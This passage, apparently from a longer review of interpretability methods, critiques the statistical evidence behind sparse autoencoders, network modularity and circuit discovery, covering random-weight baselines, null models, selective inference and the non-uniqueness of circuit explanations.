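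### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

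In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

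The figure of 7 to 9 percent slightly overstates the failure, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 16. By that formula, the most common 8 percent of features account for roughly 55 percent of all the times a feature is active, and many of the missing features hardly ever appeared. An SAE that finds the common features is quite different from one that finds nothing, though it would probably miss a rare but dangerous feature.

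For real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions *d*ⱼ are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that the latents look for are random and fixed, while the decoder and the thresholds for activation learn.

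Besides reconstruction and automated explanations, they used two tests of individual latents. In sparse probing, they chose the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples and measured how accurately it classified text. In causal editing, they tried to change one fact without changing others, for instance by transferring latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would predict Japan as the country Paris is in but still predict French as the language spoken there.

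The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures do not come from one baseline. For BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three random seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Editing |
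|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The summary takes its probing score from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and its editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the random directions in two ways and used the better one for each baseline. They report this openly, but choosing the best baseline for each measure after seeing the results gives the baselines the same advantage a researcher gets by reporting her best metric. No single random dictionary here matched the trained one on every measure.

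The soft-frozen decoder is also not very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. It can then be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any learned direction at right angles to it, giving a cosine of 0.6 with the learned direction. The closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction, and conclude that these SAEs must work by combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out close alignment with most features, but partial alignment could still be very useful.

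When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, or about 18 degrees, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. They interpreted this small loss as a sign that the measures are insensitive to what an SAE learns. But the score fell further, to 0.562, with directions drawn in the same way and completely fixed. This larger drop suggests that even a small learned component contributes much to editing. The probing score showed no such drop. It was 0.637 at the tightest limit and 0.669 with fixed directions. Probing depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn in all these versions. Korznikov and colleagues also have other evidence for their interpretation. One ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, after only 5 percent of its training, when most of its decoder directions had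 barely moved.

They also tested whether the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than five baselines, using two kinds of SAE and three layers in two language models. (Two types of baseline count twice, once for each way of drawing random directions.) The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with the best latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. If there were no real differences, the 60 probing and editing tests would give about three significant results at the 0.05 level, so 41 is far too many to be luck. Ten of the 19 exceptions involve the soft-frozen decoder, which the trained SAEs significantly beat in 2 of 6 comparisons for probing and none of the 6 for editing. Against the strictly frozen versions, they were significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons for probing and 20 of 24 for editing.

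Three seeds per version is a weak test, so even the exceptions don't show that the SAEs are equally good. For a BatchTopK SAE on Llama-3-8B, the trained version scored 0.766 on probing and the frozen-decoder version scored 0.709, but the difference was not significant.

The editing scores average how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score around 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs on that model scored only about 0.53, and those in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B about 0.51. In these settings the baselines come close to the trained SAEs mainly because none of the edits work well. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative, and there the strictly frozen versions scored clearly lower than the trained SAEs.

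Korznikov and colleagues have better support for their claim that a good score does not show that a dictionary is meaningful. A frozen decoder's best latent classified text with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and a soft-frozen SAE got explanation scores of 0.88. They attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by chance. As with the direction in GPT-2's MLP block, testing on new data would not reveal the problem, because a random direction through a trained network's activations can have a real relationship with a concept. Comparison with other dictionaries can reveal it, so they recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing them on each measure.

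### Choosing a null model

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse. An SAE could pass one of these tests and fail the other, because they concern different claims. The same is true of the other controls that researchers use with probes, neurons and SAEs:

| Control | What it keeps | What a better result from the real analysis suggests |
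|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training produced something that the method detects |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, plus learned word vectors | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| One random block | Every other part of the network | The learned weights in that block matter |
| Earlier training checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | The structure developed later in training |
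| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| One random label per word | The network, and each word's identity | The probe does more than look up words |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons matter, or later layers depend on this arrangement |
| Random dictionary | The trained network and its activations | Learning the dictionary helped |

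If the politeness researcher shuffles her labels, repeats her search and gets much worse results, she can say that the activations contain information about politeness. Random networks may contain it too, since most of them will respond differently to sentences with "please" in them. In the film-review experiment, every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, so every layer would probably have looked like a success compared with shuffled labels, though none did compared with random networks. Both results can be correct, because comparing with shuffled labels tests what one can read from BERT's activations, while comparing with random networks tests what training added.

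If she wants to claim that the network works out politeness from context, random layers on trained embeddings are a better control than a fully random network. Training could have put "please" and "kindly" close together in the embeddings even if the later layers add nothing about politeness. She could make the test harder by using requests whose politeness depends on word order or on an earlier sentence.

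Rotating the activations would be useless for her. A rotation turns the whole space without changing any distances, so for every direction in the original activations there is one in the rotated activations with the same values. Her best linear probe would therefore do equally well on every rotated version, and the p-value would be (1 + *B*)/(*B* + 1) = 1, however well the network represents politeness. But if she had claimed that one neuron represents politeness, a rotation would be a very good control, because it replaces the neurons with random directions. The same comparison undermined the labels for BERT's output neurons.

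Some of these controls take little compute. Shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the language model, and Méloux and colleagues note that several null models need a single forward pass or less. Retraining SAEs takes more compute. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU, so a test with 20 random versions would take ten days on that GPU for each layer and setting. People who study partitions and circuits have their own null models, such as shuffled networks and random circuits.

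### Structure that comes from the input

One can object that a random network differs from the dead salmon. The salmon did not process the photographs, whereas a random transformer receives real sentences and passes on much of their structure. If an SAE finds a latent for "tasks" in its activations, the latent is correct, because the word was in the input. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may be faithfully describing a simple computation that random networks perform.

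They illustrate it with a small calculation. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. An SAE may therefore be able to describe *Wx* with as few features as *x*. Because real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, Heap and colleagues also tried small random networks with a nonlinear step. The networks' outputs seemed sparse even when the inputs were pure noise, so random networks may create some of this structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not know which effect is more important in transformers.

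The objection is right about what the activations contain, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a failed control. Trained and random networks can get the same average score even though their latents differ, as the entropy results show, and an equal score doesn't mean the trained network's latents are artefacts. A trained network can also use a feature that didn't come from training. For example, a language model surely uses the identity of the current word, which random weights would also have preserved.

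People usually train an SAE to find out what the model has learned, not which words were in the input, and they often cite explanation scores or reconstruction quality as evidence that they have succeeded. If an SAE trained on a random network scores as well, that is a fair objection, even if all the latents it finds track real structure in the input. The more structure the input already has, the weaker a high score is as evidence about training, and language has a great deal of structure.

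Random networks can't show whether a trained model uses the structure it inherits. Heap and colleagues could measure how much a model's predictions worsened when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction, but this measurement was meaningful only for the trained model, because the random ones already predicted text very badly. To learn whether the model relies on a latent for "tasks", a researcher has to intervene on that latent in the trained network and compare the effect with that of intervening on other latents active on the same text.

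## Dividing a network into modules

Researchers who partition a network hope to find groups of units that interact mainly with each other, so that they can study a few dozen modules instead of thousands of neurons. They usually let an algorithm choose the partition with the best score it can find, so a good score is partly a result of the search.

### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a strength. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so a neuron that strongly suppresses another counts as closely connected to it.

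They scored partitions with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, one divides the strength of the edges that leave it by the group's volume, which is the total edge strength of all its neurons, and then adds up the results. A low n-cut is good. Dividing it by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge strength that leaves the group. Another common score is modularity, for which higher is better:

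modularity = sum over groups of [*l*/*L* − (*v*/2*L*)²]

Here *L* is the total strength of all edges, *l* is the strength of the edges inside the group, and *v* is the group's volume. The squared term is roughly the share of edge strength expected inside the group if edges were placed independently of the grouping.

One example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, drawn as a top row and a bottom row. The four connections along the rows each have strength 4, and the four diagonal connections between rows each have strength 1, so *L* is 20. A connection inside a group counts twice towards the group's volume, once for each end.

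| Partition | Inside each group | Leaving each group | n-cut | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row and bottom row | 8 | 4 | 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4 | 2 × (8/20 − 1/4) = 0.3 |
| The same, with the two outputs swapped | 5 | 10 | 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0 | 2 × (5/20 − 1/4) = 0 |

A real network has too many partitions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which approximates the best n-cut. The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of edge strengths to give each neuron a few coordinates, which tend to place strongly connected neurons close together. It then places a chosen number of centres among these points, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

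The analyst has many choices. She can ask for four groups or 32, and partition the whole network or one layer at a time. She can measure the edge between two neurons by its weight or by how closely their activations correlate. She can also use another algorithm, such as Louvain or Leiden, which builds groups by moving nodes between them whenever that improves a score.

### High scores in random graphs

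Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated how modular a graph looks when its links are random. One example has 200 nodes, with each pair linked with probability 0.02, which gives about 400 links. Dividing the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the links leaves about 8 links inside each group. The best division has about 36 inside each group, which together make up 63 percent of all links. By their formula, its modularity is about 0.49, compared with roughly zero for an arbitrary division.

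Any particular partition is very unlikely to score this well, but the algorithm looks for the best one, and there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups of similar size. Guimerà and colleagues note that a random graph can score as high as one built with modules. They recommend always comparing a graph's modularity with that of random graphs. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* provides estimates of modularity for random graphs in which some nodes have many more links than others.

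Random graphs with fewer links per node have higher modularity. Researchers often prune neural networks by removing the smallest weights, which could raise their modularity even if the remaining connections were arranged at random.

Having higher modularity than a random graph doesn't establish that a network has modules, either. Suppose 1,000 nodes stand in a ring and each is linked to the five nearest on either side. By the formulas of Guimerà and colleagues, the ring's modularity is about 0.89, while a random graph with as many links would score about 0.32. Yet the ring has no natural boundaries, since shifting every dividing line by one node would give the same score. A network whose neurons each respond to a small patch of an image might score higher than random graphs for a similar reason.

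### Networks with shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. They partitioned the copies with the same algorithm as the original, so selection could improve the copies' scores just as it could improve the original's. A network that scores better than all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, or just under 0.02.

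They trained small image classifiers in several ways. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, while L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights, and L1 tends to push many towards zero. The table shows the average n-cuts for 12 groups after pruning 90 percent of the weights. The fully connected and small convolutional networks classified handwritten digits, and the VGGs, which are larger convolutional networks, classified small colour photographs. The number in brackets is how many of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

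| Training method | Fully connected | Small convolutional | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 8.88 vs 9.18 shuffled (5) | 10.46 vs 10.03 (0) | 8.13 vs 3.60 (0) |
| Dropout | 8.35 vs 9.25 (5) | 10.27 vs 10.07 (0) | 6.34 vs 7.98 (5) |
| L1 | 10.06 vs 2.72 (0) | 9.31 vs 3.05 (0) | 4.70 vs 0.74 (0) |
| L2 | 8.34 vs 8.60 (3) | 10.75 vs 9.76 (0) | 8.70 vs 1.73 (0) |
| Dropout and L2 | not tested | not tested | 6.14 vs 7.99 (4) |

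Chance can't explain the positive results, since the probability of all five networks beating all their copies by chance is about three in a billion. But the shuffled copies had the better average score in eight of the 13 conditions. Pruning also reversed some results. All five small convolutional networks trained with L2 beat their copies before pruning, and none did afterwards. None of the VGGs trained with dropout beat their copies before pruning, but all five did afterwards.

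Some of the negative results may be misleading. Filan and colleagues found that a few networks trained with L2 had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. They thought these scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the score was well above zero. They disclose this choice, but they made it after seeing the result. The shuffled copies of networks trained with L1 may also have misleadingly low n-cuts, since a few large weights scattered at random could easily leave small groups nearly isolated. A trained network with a higher n-cut than its shuffled copies may therefore still have modules.

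The differences are also modest where the trained networks are more modular than their shuffled copies. In the fully connected networks trained with dropout, about 70 percent of the average group's edge strength leaves the group, compared with 77 percent in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan and colleagues also compared six large image classifiers trained by other researchers with 100 shuffled copies each. Five had a lower n-cut than all their copies, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99 of them. The n-cut of one classifier, ResNet-50, was about 60 standard deviations below the mean of its copies, but this was a difference of only 1.4 percent.

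In one study, the result depended on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues trained 40 pruned networks, with and without dropout, and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. When they used four, seven or ten groups, the network was more modular than all its copies in 116 of 120 comparisons. When they used two groups, this was true of none of the 40 networks. An analyst who had tried only two groups would have concluded that these networks have no modular structure.

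Shuffling keeps the same set of weights in each layer, including the number of zeros, so it controls for the tendency of uneven weights to produce good partitions regardless of their positions. But it destroys all information about which neurons the weights connect, including each neuron's overall connection strength. In another control, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights among themselves, which preserves the pattern of connections left by pruning. These copies scored better than fully shuffled ones but worse than the trained networks in the study, so the arrangement of the weight values contributed something beyond the pattern of connections.

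To test how this structure relates to the task, they trained networks to recognise two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. These networks beat their shuffled copies by more than did networks that saw two digits of the same class and only had to name it. That fits the idea that separate parts of the network handle separate halves of the image. But they also trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and beat all their copies, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. Memorising random labels has no meaningful sub-tasks, so beating shuffled copies is weak evidence that the groups do anything a person could name.

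### Modules against random groups of neurons

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what the modules do. They split each module by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated a group, and how strongly a single artificial image could activate the whole group. They also used two measures of whether a group was tied to particular classes of image.

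This produced many comparisons, which they combined in stages. They ranked each group against its 19 comparison groups and merged the ranks from each network into a single p-value. Where they had trained five networks in the same way, they also merged those five p-values. That left 80 tests, covering several kinds of network, four ways of partitioning them and the four measures. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all 80 tests, and 40 remained significant.

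Of the 20 tests on each measure, 19 were significant for the drop in accuracy and 15 for the response to a single image, but only two were significant for one class measure and four for the other. The groups therefore seem to share something about the input other than its class. Partitions based on weights did about as well overall as those based on activations, which surprised the researchers because weights contain no direct information about how neurons behave on real images.

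In the accuracy test, the average module was clearly more important than the average random group in only five of the 20 conditions, and in some VGGs it was clearly less important even though the p-value was tiny. This can happen because the method for merging ranks gives most weight to groups near the top, so a few very important groups can produce a significant result. Hod and colleagues count this as a success because they want to screen for groups worth studying. It is weaker evidence that the partition as a whole divides the network into working parts.

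Random groups are also an easy control to beat if modules contain near-duplicate neurons, which would respond to the same image and might be important together. Hod and colleagues argue that duplicates do not fully explain the results. They reason that activations should reveal duplicates better than weights do, yet partitions based on activations were not reliably better. They also cite networks trained without regularisation, which should have fewer duplicates. However, the image-response figures for those networks are identical to their ablation figures, which looks like a copying error.

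### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Work on language models has brought a further problem. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped the weight matrices of Llama 2 and two related models. They had ChatGPT list the cognitive skills that questions in 174 datasets require, and pruned the model separately for each dataset to see which matrices it relied on. From these results they built a skill profile for each matrix. They then linked matrices with similar profiles, grouped them with Louvain, and used a chi-squared test to check whether the groups differed in their skills. The p-value was below 0.05 in every setting.

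But the algorithm had formed the groups from those skill profiles, so the groups would tend to differ in skills even if the profiles were mostly noise. If you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split them at zero, the upper half will average about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. A standard test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the numbers. Under that assumption, noise would typically produce a difference of around 0.2 between two groups of 50, so the actual difference of 1.6 gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵.

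Biologists often do this with single-cell data. They measure the activity of many genes in each cell, cluster the cells into supposed types, and then test whether the types differ. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that using one set of cells for clustering and another for testing does not make the test valid. The cells in the second set still have to be assigned to clusters, and the assignment depends on the same measurements that are then tested.

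Their solution is a p-value that considers only datasets that would have produced these two clusters. Assuming the true means are equal, it gives the share of those datasets with a difference at least as large as the observed one. To calculate it, they imagine moving the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, leaving everything else fixed, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one example, the observed distance is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. An ordinary test would compare 4 with every distance that noise could produce, while theirs compares it only with distances above 2.8.

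The clustering algorithm returned three clusters when run on 600 memory T cells, a single cell type with no known subgroups. An ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three real cell types, the selective test's p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷. But the test can miss real differences. In data on penguins, it failed to separate three of the five pairs of clusters that contained different species.

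The basic test also assumes normally distributed data, independent observations and a known variance, and these assumptions would be hard to defend for units in a neural network. Gao and colleagues estimated the variance in their applications, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) addresses the same problem. For a study like that of Bhandari and colleagues, it would be simpler to shuffle the skills among the datasets many times, each time rebuilding the graph, finding new groups and recalculating the chi-squared statistic.

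Unlike with cells, researchers can measure the same neurons again on new text without reassigning them to groups. This removes the bias from noise in the first text. But a difference that persists on new text shows only that the groups differ, which they would under almost any division based on a real property. For example, if one splits people at the median height and measures them again, the tall group will still be taller, even though the two groups aren't different kinds of people.

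Bhandari and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not have this problem. They fine-tuned each group of matrices on tasks that matched it, then compared the results with fine-tuning random sets of the same size. Fine-tuning the groups gave no clear advantage in accuracy over the random sets, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. They accept that their groups are not strictly specialised.

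### Communities of neurons in Llama

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a comparison with chance to decide which neurons to link in their graph. For each of about ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which five MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the predicted next token. They linked two neurons if the pair appeared together at least five times and at least eight standard deviations more often than the neurons' individual frequencies would predict. They then ran the Leiden algorithm at six levels of detail and pooled the resulting groups.

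A threshold of eight standard deviations would let through almost no false links among the roughly 92 billion pairs if the counts were normally distributed, but counts of rare events are not. By the usual formula, two neurons expected to appear together 0.3 times would pass if they appeared together five times. This would happen by chance for about one such pair in 60,000, so the graph may contain many false links. Much therefore depends on the later tests, which used another ten million prompts.

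A group of neurons passed the test on a prompt if ablating the group changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and ablating nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little. One group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", sampled regardless of whether the group had passed on them. They measured changes with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The median divergence was 4.99 when they ablated the six neurons. It was 0.053 when they kept those six, along with four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20 percent of prompts, and ablated the rest. Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

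On 10.3 percent of the new prompts, at least one group passed, meaning that it accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. This figure counts a pass by any group on any of several sets of layers, so it is also the result of a large search. Random neurons had a weak effect, which suggests that chance groups would rarely pass, although random groups of frequently influential neurons would be a harder control. The groups can also overlap, so they do not partition the whole network.

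## Circuits when the same network is analysed in many ways

Circuit researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if it had only one. If several circuits can reproduce the behaviour, the one they find may depend on their data and settings.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network small enough to check by hand. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals the input. Each of the four candidate circuits can be tested by setting the units outside it to zero. The table gives the output in each case.

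| Circuit | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A set to 1 | *X* = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of outputs measure ordinary faithfulness. Three circuits match the full network perfectly, and more data can't separate them because there are only two possible inputs. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both units but leaves A alone and B alone. No general rule about simplicity can separate those two, since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

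The last two columns add interventions. If *X* is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1. The circuit with B alone doesn't contain A, so it still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network everywhere, but the preference for small circuits had ruled it out.

Setting A to 1 is the same as patching in its activation from the other input, so ordinary activation patching can provide this evidence. Extra interventions may reduce the number of circuits that fit perfectly but can't increase it. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

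### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit trained networks. They used tiny networks so they could try every candidate. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

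They searched in two ways. First, they ran every possible circuit, kept those with perfect accuracy, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. This gave 85 circuits and 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 536 per circuit. Second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm.

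The first count is inflated, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Ten idle connections could turn one circuit into 1,024. Interpretations multiply in a similar way. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. These interpretations are not rivals, since both follow from the fact that the neuron adds its inputs.

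Some of the competing algorithms are also very similar. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 logical formulas up to a certain depth, and four fitted perfectly. But all four combine the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, and place the first fact in the same neuron. The main ambiguity is that two other neurons both carry the second fact, much like A and B in the hand-built network.

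Even after these adjustments, unique explanations were rare. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. The counts fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, but stopped falling at about four gates.

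They also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. As with the random networks described earlier, a perfect fit is therefore not evidence that training produced a mechanism.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues listed those in part of a medium-sized one. They trained a network with a few very narrow final layers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Those final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the layers' output. Any of these circuits, combined with all the earlier layers, reproduces the full network's answers on the same images.

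### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from the research literature. For two of them, the right answer was known, because a compiler had built the transformers to run specific programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text, for instance by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".
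- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.
- The indirect object circuit, in GPT-2 small, performs the task with Mary and John described earlier.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Three of the tests are strict. The first checks whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. If it does, the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues accepted anything from 40 to 60 percent, but the four circuits scored higher on only 3 to 24 percent.

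The second test concerns localisation. If only the circuit performs the task, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts. Shi and colleagues measured this relationship, compared it with the values they got after shuffling the scores, and found that only the induction circuit passed.

The third test looks for unnecessary connections. Since nobody knows beforehand which connections are unnecessary, Shi and colleagues created some for comparison. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it clearly does not have a larger effect than 90 percent of these random removals.

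They also compared the circuits with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. In one comparison, they removed the published circuit and measured the damage, then did the same with 100 random circuits of equal size. They drew the random circuits first from the rest of the model and then from the whole model.

| Test | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
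|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit performs like the full model | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Nothing about the task remains without it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No unnecessary connections | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Removal is worse than removing random circuits from the rest of the model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Removal is worse than removing random circuits from the whole model | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

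The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, without losing faithfulness.

Both compiled circuits met all three strict criteria, so a correct circuit can pass the tests in a model built to contain one. A correct circuit could still fail in a model with redundant parts. In the network with two pathways, removing either A or B from the full circuit changes nothing, so the third test would label each unnecessary. Passing the first two tests means only that Shi and colleagues did not detect a problem, and problems are harder to detect with less data. They did not measure how often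 these tests miss a real problem.

In another comparison, the published indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The published induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because if a behaviour depends on 50 particular connections, a random 90 percent of the model's connections will include all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore also estimated how often a random circuit contained the whole published circuit. If the published circuit is exactly what the model needs, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this than the docstring circuit did.

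### How much depends on the analyst

Shi and colleagues found that removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, for example one with different names. This can happen because "removing the entire model" under that method means running it on the other prompt, which needn't be the worst case. The pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

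Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined choices like this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. According to Mahale's summary, they found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method can greatly alter faithfulness scores, so a score depends on the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

Researchers testing a circuit must choose whether to keep only the connections in it or every outgoing connection of its components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for a set of connections in the language model Pythia-1.4b. The model got about 12 percent of answers right with only those connections, and about 97 percent with every outgoing connection of the same components. Most circuit studies use the second, more lenient method.

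In neuroscience, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found that many research teams reached different results when they analysed the same functional MRI data to answer the same question. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A single researcher can imitate this variety of approaches by running every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reporting how the conclusions vary, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis.

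A simpler approach is to vary one thing at a time, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Many circuit searches estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

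They then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts at random with replacement. They used three tasks and three models, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits of ten connections each that share five overlap by 5/15, or 33 percent. Resampling gave an average overlap of 56 percent, well below the 80 percent that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. New datasets from the same source gave 79 percent, and paraphrased prompts gave 80 percent.

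Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing another dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual connections are to sampling noise, but new datasets contain sampling noise too.

Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same search found circuits with 28 and 10 connections. They shared three connections, an overlap of 8.6 percent. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

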